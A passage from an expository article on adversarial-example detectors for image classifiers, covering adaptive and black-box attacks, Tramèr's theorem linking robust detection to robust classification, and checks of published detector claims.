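Dropout did force attackers to change images more. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 change grew about fivefold to 1.1, and Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken. A change of that size is still invisible to people, but it is more than twice the common L2 budget of 0.5, so under that budget the detector would probably have stopped many of these attacks.

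Tramèr and colleagues also bypassed the noise-based detector of Yu and colleagues, which they consider very similar in spirit to the log-odds test. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) reduced the accuracy of four later defences to 0% while keeping each detector's AUROC below 0.5.

### Attackers with less access

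These attackers could see the network's weights, which many real attackers cannot. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested the log-odds detector against attackers who had to train a substitute network, make adversarial examples for it, and try them on the real system. The attackers had between 1% and 100% of the original training images and labelled them by querying the defended system.

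The table gives the share of attacked images that the system either classified correctly or rejected. The attack is MIM, which is BIM with momentum. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing.

| Training images available | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, with detector | Fashion-MNIST, no defence | Fashion-MNIST, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 89.7% | 47.5% | 54.0% |
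| 25% | 59.7% | 75.8% | 13.5% | 16.0% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 61.1% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 58.8% | 11.4% | 11.1% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 57.8% | 11.1% | 13.5% |

The average gain was 19.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but only 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST. The detector may help on CIFAR-10 partly because, when it rejects a query, the attacker gets no class label for that image and cannot use it to train the substitute model.

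The detector also lowered accuracy on clean images by about 21 points for CIFAR-10 and 18 for Fashion-MNIST. Roth and colleagues, who corrected the labels of flagged images, had reported a loss of only 0.2 points for their wide ResNet. Some of the difference may be because Mahmood and colleagues built their own version of the detector and calibrated it on much weaker attacks, with changes of about 1.3/255 on CIFAR-10.

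The detector rejected so many images that rejecting as many at random would have produced part of its gain. If the lost accuracy came from wrongly rejected images, the detector rejected about 23% of the CIFAR-10 images that the network had classified correctly. Rejecting 23% of all images at random would have stopped 23% of the successful attacks. Against the attacker with all the training images, that is a gain of about 17 points, roughly half of the detector's 31.9. On Fashion-MNIST, the same calculation also gives about 17 points, but the detector gained only 2.4, so it was much more likely to reject a correctly classified clean image than a successful attack.

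So the detector offers some protection on CIFAR-10 when the attacker cannot see the network, but it greatly lowers clean accuracy. The results do not show that it would protect against attacks on other data.

### Could any logit detector work?

Hosseini and colleagues drew a much broader conclusion from their experiments, that logit statistics cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. A simple argument supports this. A detector that uses only a fixed set of numbers must make the same decision about any two images that share those numbers. If an attacker can always reproduce the numbers of some natural image that the detector accepts, retraining or redesigning the detector will not help. The argument therefore depends on how freely the attacker can set the logits within the perturbation budget.

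The attacker seems to have a great deal of freedom on ordinary networks, but the experiments do not prove that every logit detector must fail on them. Both groups used CIFAR-10 and an L∞ budget of 8/255, and the 25 rounds of training tested one small detector whose only input was the average of the noisy logits. A detector could also use, for example, how much the logits vary between noisy copies, which would give the attacker more numbers to match. These studies did not show that this would be enough, and the failure of the test with ten noise sources is discouraging.

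The larger gap concerns classifiers already trained to be robust. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier evidence that giving an image the logits of another class is hard when the classifier is adversarially trained, so they expect their logit-matching attack would probably not work there. They leave open how well the log-odds test would do on such a classifier and whether a better attack exists.

The limit on the wrong class's margin, $Ld - m$, given in the discussion of single-input detectors, shows why steepness could matter. In the example there, the limit was 2 for the less steep network. If natural images of the wrong class usually have margins around 7, an attacker on that network cannot imitate them within the budget. The steeper network's limit was far above 7, so it would not prevent the imitation.

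A recent detector by Vashagh and Razavi-Far gets some of its strength from robust training, although it uses more than the classifier's own logits. They leave the original classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to recover the correct label of images designed to fool both networks. The detector rejects an image if the verifier gives too little probability to the class that the original classifier chose. On CIFAR-10, 57% of successful L∞ attacks on the classifier also got past the verifier, while at least 97% got past a threshold on softmax confidence.

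An L2 attack that the verifier had not seen in training evaded it 96% of the time, though the attack could make perturbations of up to 3.0, six times the common L2 limit. The verifier is also less accurate on clean images than the original classifier, at 85.7% compared with 93.0%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far found that detection improved mostly because they trained the verifier on attacks aimed at it, which is close to ordinary adversarial training. Their detector works better than a confidence threshold largely because the verifier has learned to classify attacked images correctly.

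## The theorem linking robust detection to robust classification

Adaptive attacks show that particular detectors fail, but they cannot rule out a better one. Tramèr proved a theorem that covers all detectors, whether or not they use logits. A detector that is robust at a perturbation budget of ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust at ε/2, and vice versa. Both constructions rely on a search that is far too slow to run in practice, so Tramèr calls the two problems near-equivalent only "if we disregard their computational complexity".

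### Risk, robust risk and robust risk with detection

The theorem compares three error rates. Each is an average over images $x$ with correct labels $y$, and each uses an indicator, $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$, which is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

The risk of a classifier or detector $f$ is the share of unaltered images that it fails to label correctly:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \neq y\}\right]$$

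Tramèr writes a detector's rejection as ⊥. Since ⊥ is never the correct label, rejecting an unaltered image counts as an error.

The robust risk is for classifiers that cannot reject. It is the share of images for which some change within the budget produces a wrong label:

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(\hat{x}) \neq y\}\right]$$

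Here $\hat{x}$ is the altered image and $d$ measures distance, for example in L∞. The maximum is 1 if any allowed change causes a mistake, so robust risk is one minus robust accuracy.

The robust risk with detection lets the detector reject altered images without penalty:

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(x) \neq y \ \text{ or } \ f(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}\right]$$

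A detector succeeds on an image only if it labels the unaltered image correctly and, for every altered version within the budget, either gives the correct label or rejects that version. The table applies the definitions to four photographs of cats.

| Unaltered image | Altered versions within the budget | Error in risk? | Error in robust risk with detection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" | All "cat" | No | No |
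| "Cat" | Some "cat", the rest rejected | No | No |
| "Cat" | One "dog", the rest rejected | No | Yes |
| Rejected | All rejected | Yes | Yes |

The detector has a risk of 25% and a robust risk with detection of 50%. The definition is strict, as the third photograph shows. A detector could reject 99.9% of the altered versions of every image and still have a robust risk with detection of 100%, if an attacker can find one version of each image that it accepts with the wrong label.

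Tramèr's definition counts rejecting an unaltered image as an error, so a detector that rejects everything has a robust risk with detection of 100%. Without this rule, its risk would be zero. The proof below also uses the rule to guarantee that every altered image has at least one accepted and correctly labelled image nearby, namely the original.

Altered images get no such protection, however small the change. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) report that on MNIST, a detector called CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean digits and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.50% at an L∞ budget of 0.4. But for 99.30% of the test digits, it also rejected some altered version within a distance of 0.02, a twentieth of the budget. An attacker who only wants the system to refuse an input could therefore easily exploit this detector, and the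 definition does not count that as a failure.

### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose a detector $f$ has a risk of α and a robust risk with detection of β at budget ε. Tramèr's theorem states that one can build a classifier $g$ from it whose risk is at most α and whose robust risk at ε/2 is at most β. The classifier works as follows on an incoming image $\hat{x}$, which an attacker may have altered:

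1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it accepts, output its label.
2. If it rejects, search the images within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label that the detector gives to that image.
3. If the detector accepts none of them, output a random label.

To prove the theorem, suppose the detector is robust at ε on an arbitrary image $x$ with label $y$. By definition, $f(x) = y$, and every image within ε of $x$ gets either the label $y$ or a rejection. Suppose an attacker then moves $x$ by at most ε/2 to $\hat{x}$. The classifier could only go wrong on $\hat{x}$ in three ways, and all of them are impossible.

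- **The detector accepts $\hat{x}$ with a wrong label.** This would contradict the detector's robustness, since $\hat{x}$ is within ε/2 of $x$ and therefore within ε.
- **The detector rejects $\hat{x}$, and the search finds an accepted image $x'$ with a wrong label.** The triangle inequality says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

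The image $x'$ is therefore within ε of $x$, and since the detector accepts it, its label must be $y$. The classifier would guess if the detector rejected $\hat{x}$ and everything within ε/2 of it. This cannot happen, because the original image $x$ is within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts $x$.

The classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every image where the detector is robust at ε, so its robust risk is at most β. On unaltered images, the classifier gives the same label as the detector whenever the detector accepts. Any unaltered image the detector rejects already counts as a detector error, so the classifier's risk is at most α.

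The search can return any accepted image within ε/2, because all such images have the correct label. It doesn't have to recover the original photograph or find the nearest accepted image. The proof doesn't depend on how the detector works, so the detector could be a threshold on the logit margin, the log-odds noise test or a second neural network.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose each input is a single number, with all clean class A inputs at 0 and all clean class B inputs at 3. The detector labels inputs within 0.5 of 0 as A and inputs within 0.5 of 3 as B, and rejects everything else. With ε = 2, an attacker can move a class A input anywhere from −2 to 2, but the detector labels only inputs from 2.5 to 3.5 as B. The attacker can move a class B input anywhere from 1 to 5, and the detector labels no input in that range as A. The detector is therefore robust at ε = 2 for both classes.

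The theorem guarantees a classifier that is robust at distance 1. When the detector rejects an input, this classifier searches up to that distance on either side.

| Input | Detector | Accepted inputs within 1 | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | A | Not needed | A |
| 1.0 | Rejects | 0 to 0.5, all labelled A | A |
| 1.5 | Rejects | 0.5, labelled A, and 2.5, labelled B | A or B |
| 2.0 | Rejects | 2.5 to 3, all labelled B | B |
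| 5.0 | Rejects | None | Random |

An attacker with a budget of 1 can move the clean input 0 up to 1.0 and the clean input 3 down to 2.0, and the classifier labels both of these points correctly. At 1.5, the classifier's search can find accepted inputs from both classes, so its answer depends on which one the search returns. This does not contradict the theorem, because 1.5 is more than 1 away from both clean inputs.

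The input 2.0 also shows why detection allows a larger budget. With a budget of 2, an attacker could have produced it from 0 or from 3. The detector can reject it without determining which, but a classifier has to choose a label, which will be wrong for one of them.

No version of the theorem could guarantee robust classification at more than half the detector's budget. A detector that accepted only the clean inputs, 0 and 3, would be robust at every budget below 3, but a classifier can be robust for both classes only at budgets below 1.5, because at 1.5 an attacker can move both inputs to the same point.

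### The parallel with error-correcting codes

Tramèr's construction has a close counterpart in coding theory, the study of sending messages over a noisy channel. A simple code repeats each bit five times, so its codewords are 00000 for a 0 and 11111 for a 1. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions where they differ, so these codewords are 5 apart.

If noise flips between one and four bits of 00000, the result is never 11111, so the receiver can always detect the error. To correct it, the receiver picks the nearest codeword, a method called minimum distance decoding. The string 01010 is 2 away from 00000 and 3 away from 11111, so the receiver decodes it as 0. This method corrects only up to two flipped bits. With four flipped bits, 00000 might arrive as 11110, and the receiver would decode it as 1.

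The same ratio holds for any code. If a code detects up to $t$ errors, any two codewords must be more than $t$ apart, since otherwise $t$ errors could turn one into the other unnoticed. (Tramèr writes "at least" instead of "more than", but this could still happen at a distance of exactly $t$.) A string with at most $t/2$ errors is therefore closer to the original codeword than to any other.

In classification, clean images replace codewords, the attacker replaces noise, and distance in the chosen norm replaces Hamming distance. Rejecting an input corresponds to noticing that a string is not a codeword. The spacing argument also carries over. Suppose a detector is robust at ε on a photograph of a cat and on a photograph of a dog. The two photographs must be more than ε apart, because otherwise the attacker would be allowed to change the cat photograph into the dog photograph, which the detector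 accepts as "dog". So no image can be within ε/2 of both.

The parallel has limits. An engineer can choose codewords that are far apart, but a classifier has to handle images whose spacing nobody chose. The receiver also has a list of the codewords. There is no such list of all clean photographs, so the constructed classifier can only try nearby images and run the detector on each one.

### From a classifier to a detector

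For the converse, Tramèr builds a detector from a classifier $g$ whose robust risk at ε/2 is β. The detector runs $g$ on the incoming image $\hat{x}$ and searches for an image within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ that $g$ classifies differently. If one exists, the detector rejects $\hat{x}$. Otherwise it outputs $g$'s label. Tramèr proves that the detector's risk and its robust risk with detection at ε are both at most β.

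Take an image $x$ with label $y$ on which the classifier is robust at ε/2, so that every image within ε/2 of $x$ gets the label $y$. On $x$ itself, the search finds no differently classified image, and the detector outputs $y$. Now suppose that an attacker moves $x$ by at most ε to some $\hat{x}$ that the detector accepts with a wrong label. Since the detector accepted $\hat{x}$, the classifier must give that same wrong label to every image within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$. Consider the point halfway between the two images:

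$$m = \frac{x + \hat{x}}{2}, \qquad \|m - x\| = \|m - \hat{x}\| = \frac{\|\hat{x} - x\|}{2} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

The classifier must give $m$ the label $y$, because $m$ is close to $x$, and also the wrong label, because $m$ is close to $\hat{x}$. It cannot do both, so no such attack exists.

In the one-dimensional example, a classifier might label everything below 1.5 as A and everything else as B, which makes it robust at 1 for both classes. The detector built from it rejects inputs from 0.5 up to, but not including, 2.5. If an attacker moves an input from 0 to 2.0, the halfway point 1.0 is within the search distance and has a different label, A, so the detector rejects the input. The new detector accepts −10 as A, whereas the original detector would have rejected it, but an attacker with a budget of 2 cannot reach −10 from either clean input.

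### Why half the budget is the best rejection radius

The constructed detector rejects an image exactly when its input margin is at most ε/2. The stricter rule considered earlier rejects input margins up to ε, so it rejects more clean images.

Chen and colleagues prove a more general result that makes the trade-off explicit. If the detector rejects every image within $r$ of a differently classified one, a correctly classified clean image passes only if its input margin is greater than $r$. An attack succeeds only if it moves the image more than $r$ beyond the boundary, which is impossible if the input margin is greater than $\varepsilon - r$. The proof again uses a point on the line between the two images, but at a distance of at most $r$ from the attacked image instead of halfway. The table gives the input margin that a clean image needs when the budget is 8/255, with all distances in units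 of 1/255.

| Rejection radius | Margin needed to pass when clean | Margin needed to stop every attack | Margin needed for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0 | Above 8 | Above 8 |
| 2 | Above 2 | Above 6 | Above 6 |
| 4 | Above 4 | Above 4 | Above 4 |
| 6 | Above 6 | Above 2 | Above 6 |
| 8 | Above 8 | Above 0 | Above 8 |

Tramèr sets the radius to half the budget, which requires the least robustness from the classifier. A smaller radius requires a more robust classifier but avoids the behaviour that Chen and colleagues found in CCAT. For example, with a radius of 2/255 and a clean image whose input margin is above 6/255, the detector correctly classifies every altered version within 4/255 and rejects only some of the versions beyond that.

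### Distances without a halfway point

Tramèr states the converse for an arbitrary metric, meaning any measure of distance that is zero only between identical inputs, is the same in both directions and satisfies the triangle inequality. But the proof also assumes that there is a point halfway between the two inputs. This is true for norms such as L∞ and L2 when inputs can take any real values, but not for every metric.

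The converse can fail for text classifiers if the distance between two texts of equal length is the number of words that differ. "Good film" and "bad film" are 1 apart and have different labels. A classifier that labels both correctly is robust at ½ on both, because no other text is within ½ of either. If the converse held, there would also be a detector that is robust at 1 on both. That detector would have to label "bad film" negative as a clean input, but reject it or label it positive as an altered version of "good film". It can't do both, because the text is the same in each case.

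*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives the missing condition in a general form. It describes an attacker by the set of inputs reachable from each starting point, and calls a smaller set a "half" of that set if two of the smaller steps reach exactly the same inputs as one full step. For a norm, two steps of size ε/2 reach the same inputs as one step of size ε. In the example with words, steps of size ½ leave the input unchanged, so two of them do not add up to a change of one word.

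Digital images have whole-number colour values, but a halfway image still exists for an L∞ budget of 8/255. If the attacker raises a value by 7 steps, a value 3 or 4 steps above the original is within 4 steps of both the original and the altered value. At a budget of 1/255, no halfway image would exist, and the converse could fail as it does for words.

The theorem for converting a detector into a classifier holds for any metric, including the number of changed words, because its proof uses only the triangle inequality and the original input.

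### What each construction does to clean accuracy

A classifier built from a detector is at least as accurate on clean images as the detector. In the converse construction, the detector can be less accurate on clean images than the classifier, because it accepts a clean image with the correct label only if the classifier is robust on that image. Its clean accuracy therefore equals the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2.

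The loss in clean accuracy can be large. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has about 87% clean accuracy and 44% robust accuracy at 8/255. A detector built from it would have a robust accuracy with detection of about 44% at 16/255. Its clean accuracy would also be about 44%, because it would reject the 43% of images that the network classifies correctly only when they are not attacked.

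Converting a detector to a classifier and back may therefore produce a worse detector than the original. For example, a detector with 95% clean accuracy and 70% robust accuracy with detection gives a classifier with at least 70% robust accuracy. The detector built from that classifier again has at least 70% robust accuracy with detection, but the theorem guarantees only 70% clean accuracy.

### Why the search is intractable

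For CIFAR-10 and a detector that is robust at 8/255, the constructed classifier has to search all images within 4/255. Each of the 3,072 colour values can then be any of up to nine numbers, which gives about $10^{2931}$ images. In the worst case, the detector accepts only the original photograph. The theorem guarantees that an accepted image exists but does not show where it is. Gradient descent can search for one, but Tramèr points out that the problem is non-convex when the detector is a deep network. Gradient descent may therefore get stuck before reaching any accepted image.

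The converse has to establish that no differently classified image exists. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, write this kind of problem in terms of logits. For an image $\hat{x}$ with predicted class $y$ and a search radius of ε/2, the quantity to compute is

$$\min_{\|x' - \hat{x}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon/2}\ \min_{k \neq y}\ \left(z_y(x') - z_k(x')\right)$$

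This is the smallest lead of the predicted class over any other class, anywhere within the search region. The detector accepts the image if this lead is positive. The logit margin of a single input is the same lead measured only at the centre of the search region.

Computing the minimum exactly is NP-hard, so an algorithm that did it quickly for every network would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Kaulen and colleagues note that verification software has improved a lot, but hard cases often still cannot be solved. Approximating the minimum can also be hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a lower bound on the smallest successful L1 change that is always within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the true value, where $n$ is the number of neurons.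 For a million neurons, $\ln n$ is about 14.

Two kinds of approximation are practical, and they err in opposite directions. The first uses a certified classifier, which has a fast procedure for computing a lower bound on the minimum above. If the bound is positive, no differently classified image exists and the detector accepts. Otherwise it rejects, even if the image is safe, so the detector remains robust but rejects more clean images than an exact search would.

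The alternative is to run PGD from the incoming image and reject the image if PGD finds a different label. If the search fails, the detector accepts an image it should have rejected, so an attacker can look for images on which PGD fails. Chen and colleagues built such a detector on adversarially trained networks and tested it with attacks designed for it. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy with detection was 56.7%, compared with 50.0% for a confidence threshold on an adversarially trained network. They set both detectors to reject about 5% of the clean validation images that the network classified correctly.

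Chen and colleagues kept clean rejections that low by using a rejection radius of about 1.4/255 instead of the 4/255 in Tramèr's construction. With that radius, an image would need an input margin above 6.6/255 to be safe even if the search were perfect, so the detector gained much less than the full factor of two.

### Training data and computation

Sample complexity is the number of training examples that a method needs to reach a given error rate, and computational complexity is the time it takes to run. Tramèr's constructions increase computational complexity but not sample complexity, because they leave the trained detector or classifier unchanged and change only how a new image is processed. If 50,000 training images are enough to produce a detector with a given robust risk at ε, the same images are enough to produce a classifier with at most that robust risk at ε/2.

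Few researchers doubt that robust classifiers exist, since human vision seems to be one. The theorem goes further by showing how to build one from a given detector, without additional data, so a strong claim about detection implies an equally strong claim about classification. Tramèr used this implication to check 14 published detectors. How surprising a classifier built this way would be depends on whether unlimited computation at test time could make robust classification easier, which nobody knows.

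Palumbo and colleagues analysed how much data learning with a reject option needs. They assume that some detector in the family under consideration makes no errors at all, even under attack. With $n$ training examples, and with probability at least $1 - \delta$, their algorithm finds a detector whose robust risk with detection is at most on the order of

$$\frac{2^{V}\log n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

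$V$ is a VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of functions can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the family is. Here the functions check whether a detector makes an error. Because $V$ is in the exponent, raising it from 10 to 20 multiplies the main term by about 1,000.

For comparison, Palumbo and colleagues list an earlier bound for robust classification without rejection. It has the same form, with the VC dimension of the classifiers themselves in the exponent. Allowing rejection weakens the assumption, because an error-free detector can exist where an error-free classifier does not, but the exponential term remains. That fits Tramèr's theorem, although both formulas are upper bounds, so the true data requirements could be much lower.

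### Which limits on classifiers also apply to detectors

The theorem also extends impossibility results from classifiers to detectors. Suppose it is proven that, for a certain task, every classifier with at least 95% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 60% at 4/255. Then every detector with at least 95% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy with detection of at most 60% at 8/255, because a better detector would give a classifier that exceeds the 60% limit at 4/255.

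A limit on classifiers at ε implies a limit on detectors at 2ε. Tramèr's paper gives the detector's budget as ε/2, which must be a slip. In the one-dimensional example, no classifier is robust for both classes at 1.5, but the detector described there is robust at 0.75 and even at 2. The limit for detectors is 3, twice the limit for classifiers.

The transfer works only for limits that hold for every classifier, however slow. Tramèr's main example is the proof by Tsipras and colleagues that, for certain tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy. Detectors for those tasks face the same trade-off at twice the budget. Schmidt and colleagues also showed that for a synthetic task with Gaussian data, a robust classifier needs more training examples than an ordinary one, regardless of computing power. A detector needs at least as many examples to be robust at 2ε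 as a classifier needs to be equally robust at ε.

Tramèr also lists a known trade-off between robustness to different types of perturbation, such as L∞ and L2 changes. The theorem as stated does not fully cover this case. The attacker could use half of an L∞ budget, and the search could then move the image by half of an L2 budget. The combined change can exceed both budgets, and then the detector's robustness to each type separately does not guarantee anything about the image that the search finds. The argument works if the detector is also robust to such combined changes.

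Computational limits on robust classification do not carry over to detection. Bubeck and colleagues constructed tasks for which robust classifiers exist but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learning algorithm can find one. An efficiently learned detector for such a task would not contradict their result, because the theorem would turn it into a classifier that is extremely slow to run, and their result does not rule out such classifiers.

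The theorem also does not cover every meaning of detection. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) limit the computing power of both attacker and defender, and let the attacker submit any input instead of a slightly altered natural one. Their defender only has to keep the overall rate at which it flags natural inputs low. They conclude that Tramèr's reduction does not apply in their setting because the reduction assumes bounded changes and ignores computing time.

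## Checking published detection claims against the theorem

Tramèr illustrates the theorem's main use with two invented claims about CIFAR-10. One team reports a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4/255, and another reports a detector with 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. Most researchers would have doubted the first claim, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached only about 79% at 4/255 at the time. The second claim is harder to judge, because detection has no baseline as well tested as adversarial training. But the theorem implies that the detector could be converted into a very slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, so anyone who doubts the first claim should also doubt the second.

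The same reasoning works for any published detector. A reader can convert its results into a robust accuracy with detection at ε and compare that with the best robust accuracy that any classifier has reached at ε/2. If the detector's figure is higher, either the detector implies a breakthrough in robust classification that its inventors didn't report, or their attacks were too weak. Tramèr compares this to a warning sign that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave for faulty mathematical proofs, a method that seems to yield a much stronger result, which the authors never discuss.

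The implied classifier is slow, so it may be unsurprising if it beats faster ones. Tramèr responds that robust classifiers seem to lack data more than computing power. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, and the failures occur on new images. He acknowledges that this evidence is not proof.

### From error rates to robust accuracy

Few detector papers report robust accuracy with detection. Many give a false positive rate (FPR) and a false negative rate (FNR), which is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector misses. Tramèr converts them with a simple bound:

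$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv-det}} \le \text{FPR} + \text{FNR} + R$$

Here $R$ is the share of clean images that the classifier mislabels. Each of the three terms is the rate of one kind of failure: the detector rejects the clean image, an attack gets past the detector, or the classifier mislabels the clean image. The share of images with at least one failure is highest when no image has more than one, and it then equals the sum of the three rates.

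Raghuram and colleagues published a detector in 2021 that had 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Against adaptive attacks within an L2 distance of 4, it missed at most 19% of adversarial images while rejecting at most 20% of clean ones. The bound gives

$$20\% + 19\% + 5\% = 44\%$$

so the paper implicitly claims a robust accuracy with detection of at least 56%. By the theorem, there would then be a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at distance 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10%.

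The claim could imply a total error below 56%, because the failures may overlap. The total error would be 39% if the detector rejected all the clean images that the classifier mislabels, and 20% if the failures overlapped as much as possible. Any overlap makes the claim stronger, and so harder to believe.

The FNR is the weak point because it is measured only on the attacks that somebody ran. Suppose two attacks each get past a detector on 10% of images, with no overlap. An attacker who can choose between them for each image succeeds on 20%, although the paper's table reports 10% for each attack. Tramèr treats the reported rates as estimates of the worst case, so his converted figures reflect the papers' claims and don't guarantee how their detectors will perform.

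On MNIST, the same detector's results convert to a robust accuracy of at least 74% at an L2 distance of 8.9. Something is wrong here even without comparing to a benchmark, because the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class is much smaller than 8.9. An attacker could therefore often turn a 4 into a real 9, and if the detector accepts that image as a 9, it isn't robust on the original 4.

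### Why an AUROC alone is not enough

Tramèr left out papers that report only an AUROC. The bound needs the FPR and FNR at one threshold, whereas the AUROC averages over all thresholds. Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.9 show how much this can hide:

- The first catches 90% of attacks without a single false alarm, but scores the other 10% as more normal than any natural image. Its FPR and FNR add up to 10%.
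- The second catches 55% of attacks without a false alarm. After that, each further percentage point of attacks costs one percentage point of false alarms. Its FPR and FNR never add up to less than 45%.

With a clean error of 5%, the first detector's results convert to at least 85% robust accuracy with detection, and the second's to at least 50%. The best classifier's robust accuracy might be above 50% but far below 85%.

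These two cases are the extremes. If $A$ is the AUROC and $s$ is the smallest total of FPR and FNR at any threshold, then

$$1 - A \;\le\; s \;\le\; \sqrt{2(1 - A)}$$

At $A = 0.99$, $s$ lies between 1% and 14%. A very high AUROC can therefore be enough to raise suspicion if the paper also states the clean error and perturbation budget. Most AUROCs leave the range of $s$ too wide for this.

### Fourteen published detectors

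Tramèr converted the results of 14 detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For 12 of them, at least one claim implied more robustness than the best robust classifiers he compared them with. The table shows 11 of his 16 comparisons. Some of the detectors appeared earlier, and the others come from Ma and Liu, Yin and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, Miller and colleagues, and Jha and colleagues.

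| Detector | Dataset | Budget ε | Implied claim at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Log-odds test | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
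| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Ma and Liu | ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

The vast majority of these papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, which Tramèr considers the main reason for the inflated claims. Raghuram and colleagues used adaptive attacks, but Tramèr thinks these were probably far from the strongest possible.

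Some of the 12 verdicts are stronger than others. Yu and colleagues' noise-based detector exceeds its benchmark by only two percentage points, and one of the MNIST detectors does so by four. The gaps of 45 points or more are much harder to dismiss, but they occur at large budgets, where the benchmarks are least certain. Tramèr took all his CIFAR-10 benchmarks from one team, Rebuffi and colleagues. Researchers usually train L2 networks for a budget of about 0.5, and a network trained for changes of size 2 might well do better than 10% at that distance, though it would have to reach 56% to close the gap.

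Tramèr chose these 14 detectors partly because their results were easy to convert, so 12 out of 14 is not an estimate of how many detector papers overclaim in general.

### A claim that passed the check and was still wrong

The log-odds noise test is one of two detectors whose claims stayed below the benchmark, with a claim of 66% against a benchmark of 79%. It passed only because its original evaluation included an attack that used knowledge of the noise. Under ordinary PGD, the wide ResNet had an FPR of 0.2%, an FNR of 0.9% and a clean error of 3.8%. These add up to 4.9%, which implies at least 95% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255, far above the benchmark. Under the noise-averaged attack, the rates were 4.5%, 28.6% and 3.8%, which lowers the implied claim to 63%, close to Tramèr's 66%.

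A detector with 66% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 would not have been remarkable, because the converse half of the theorem turns the 79% classifier into a slow detector that achieves 79% at the same budget. The log-odds test also did not achieve 66%, since the logit-matching attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced its robust accuracy to 0%.

Passing the check is therefore no evidence that a detector is robust. The check cannot distinguish a false claim of 66% from a true one, since both are below what classifiers can already achieve. A weak adaptive evaluation can even help a detector pass, because an attack that defeats it on a quarter of the images may lower the claim into the plausible range without revealing the real weakness.

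### The comparison of certified defences

A certified defence gives a proof for individual images that no change within the budget can succeed, so a stronger attack cannot overturn its results. Tramèr compared a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues (2020) with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021), both tested on CIFAR-10 with L∞ changes.

| Detector's budget | Certified detector at this budget | Certified classifier at half this budget |
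|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The figures agree to within two percentage points. Tramèr writes that they "perfectly match" the theorem and further support the idea that detection allows about twice the budget.

This support is weaker than it looks, and he gives one reason himself. The theorem ignores computing time, but certified accuracy depends heavily on it. As Brau and colleagues point out, a network can be hard to fool even when there is no practical way to prove it, and certified accuracy is only a lower bound on robust accuracy. With unlimited time, a defender could certify any robust network by checking every image within the budget. If the 79% classifier is as robust at 4/255 as attacks suggest, exhaustive checking would certify it at 79%, and the theorem would then give a detector with 79% robust accuracy at 8/255. The theorem therefore did not limit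 the certified detector to about 39%. The agreement suggests that practical methods for certifying classifiers and detectors had progressed about equally far.

The numbers are also a weak test of the factor of two. The certified classifier has 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A detector at 8/255 should therefore have about 39% if detection allows twice the budget, and about 33% if it gives no advantage. The observed 37% is closer to 39%, but the two predictions are only six points apart, and the comparison involves one classifier and one detector on a single dataset.

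### Which verdicts would change today

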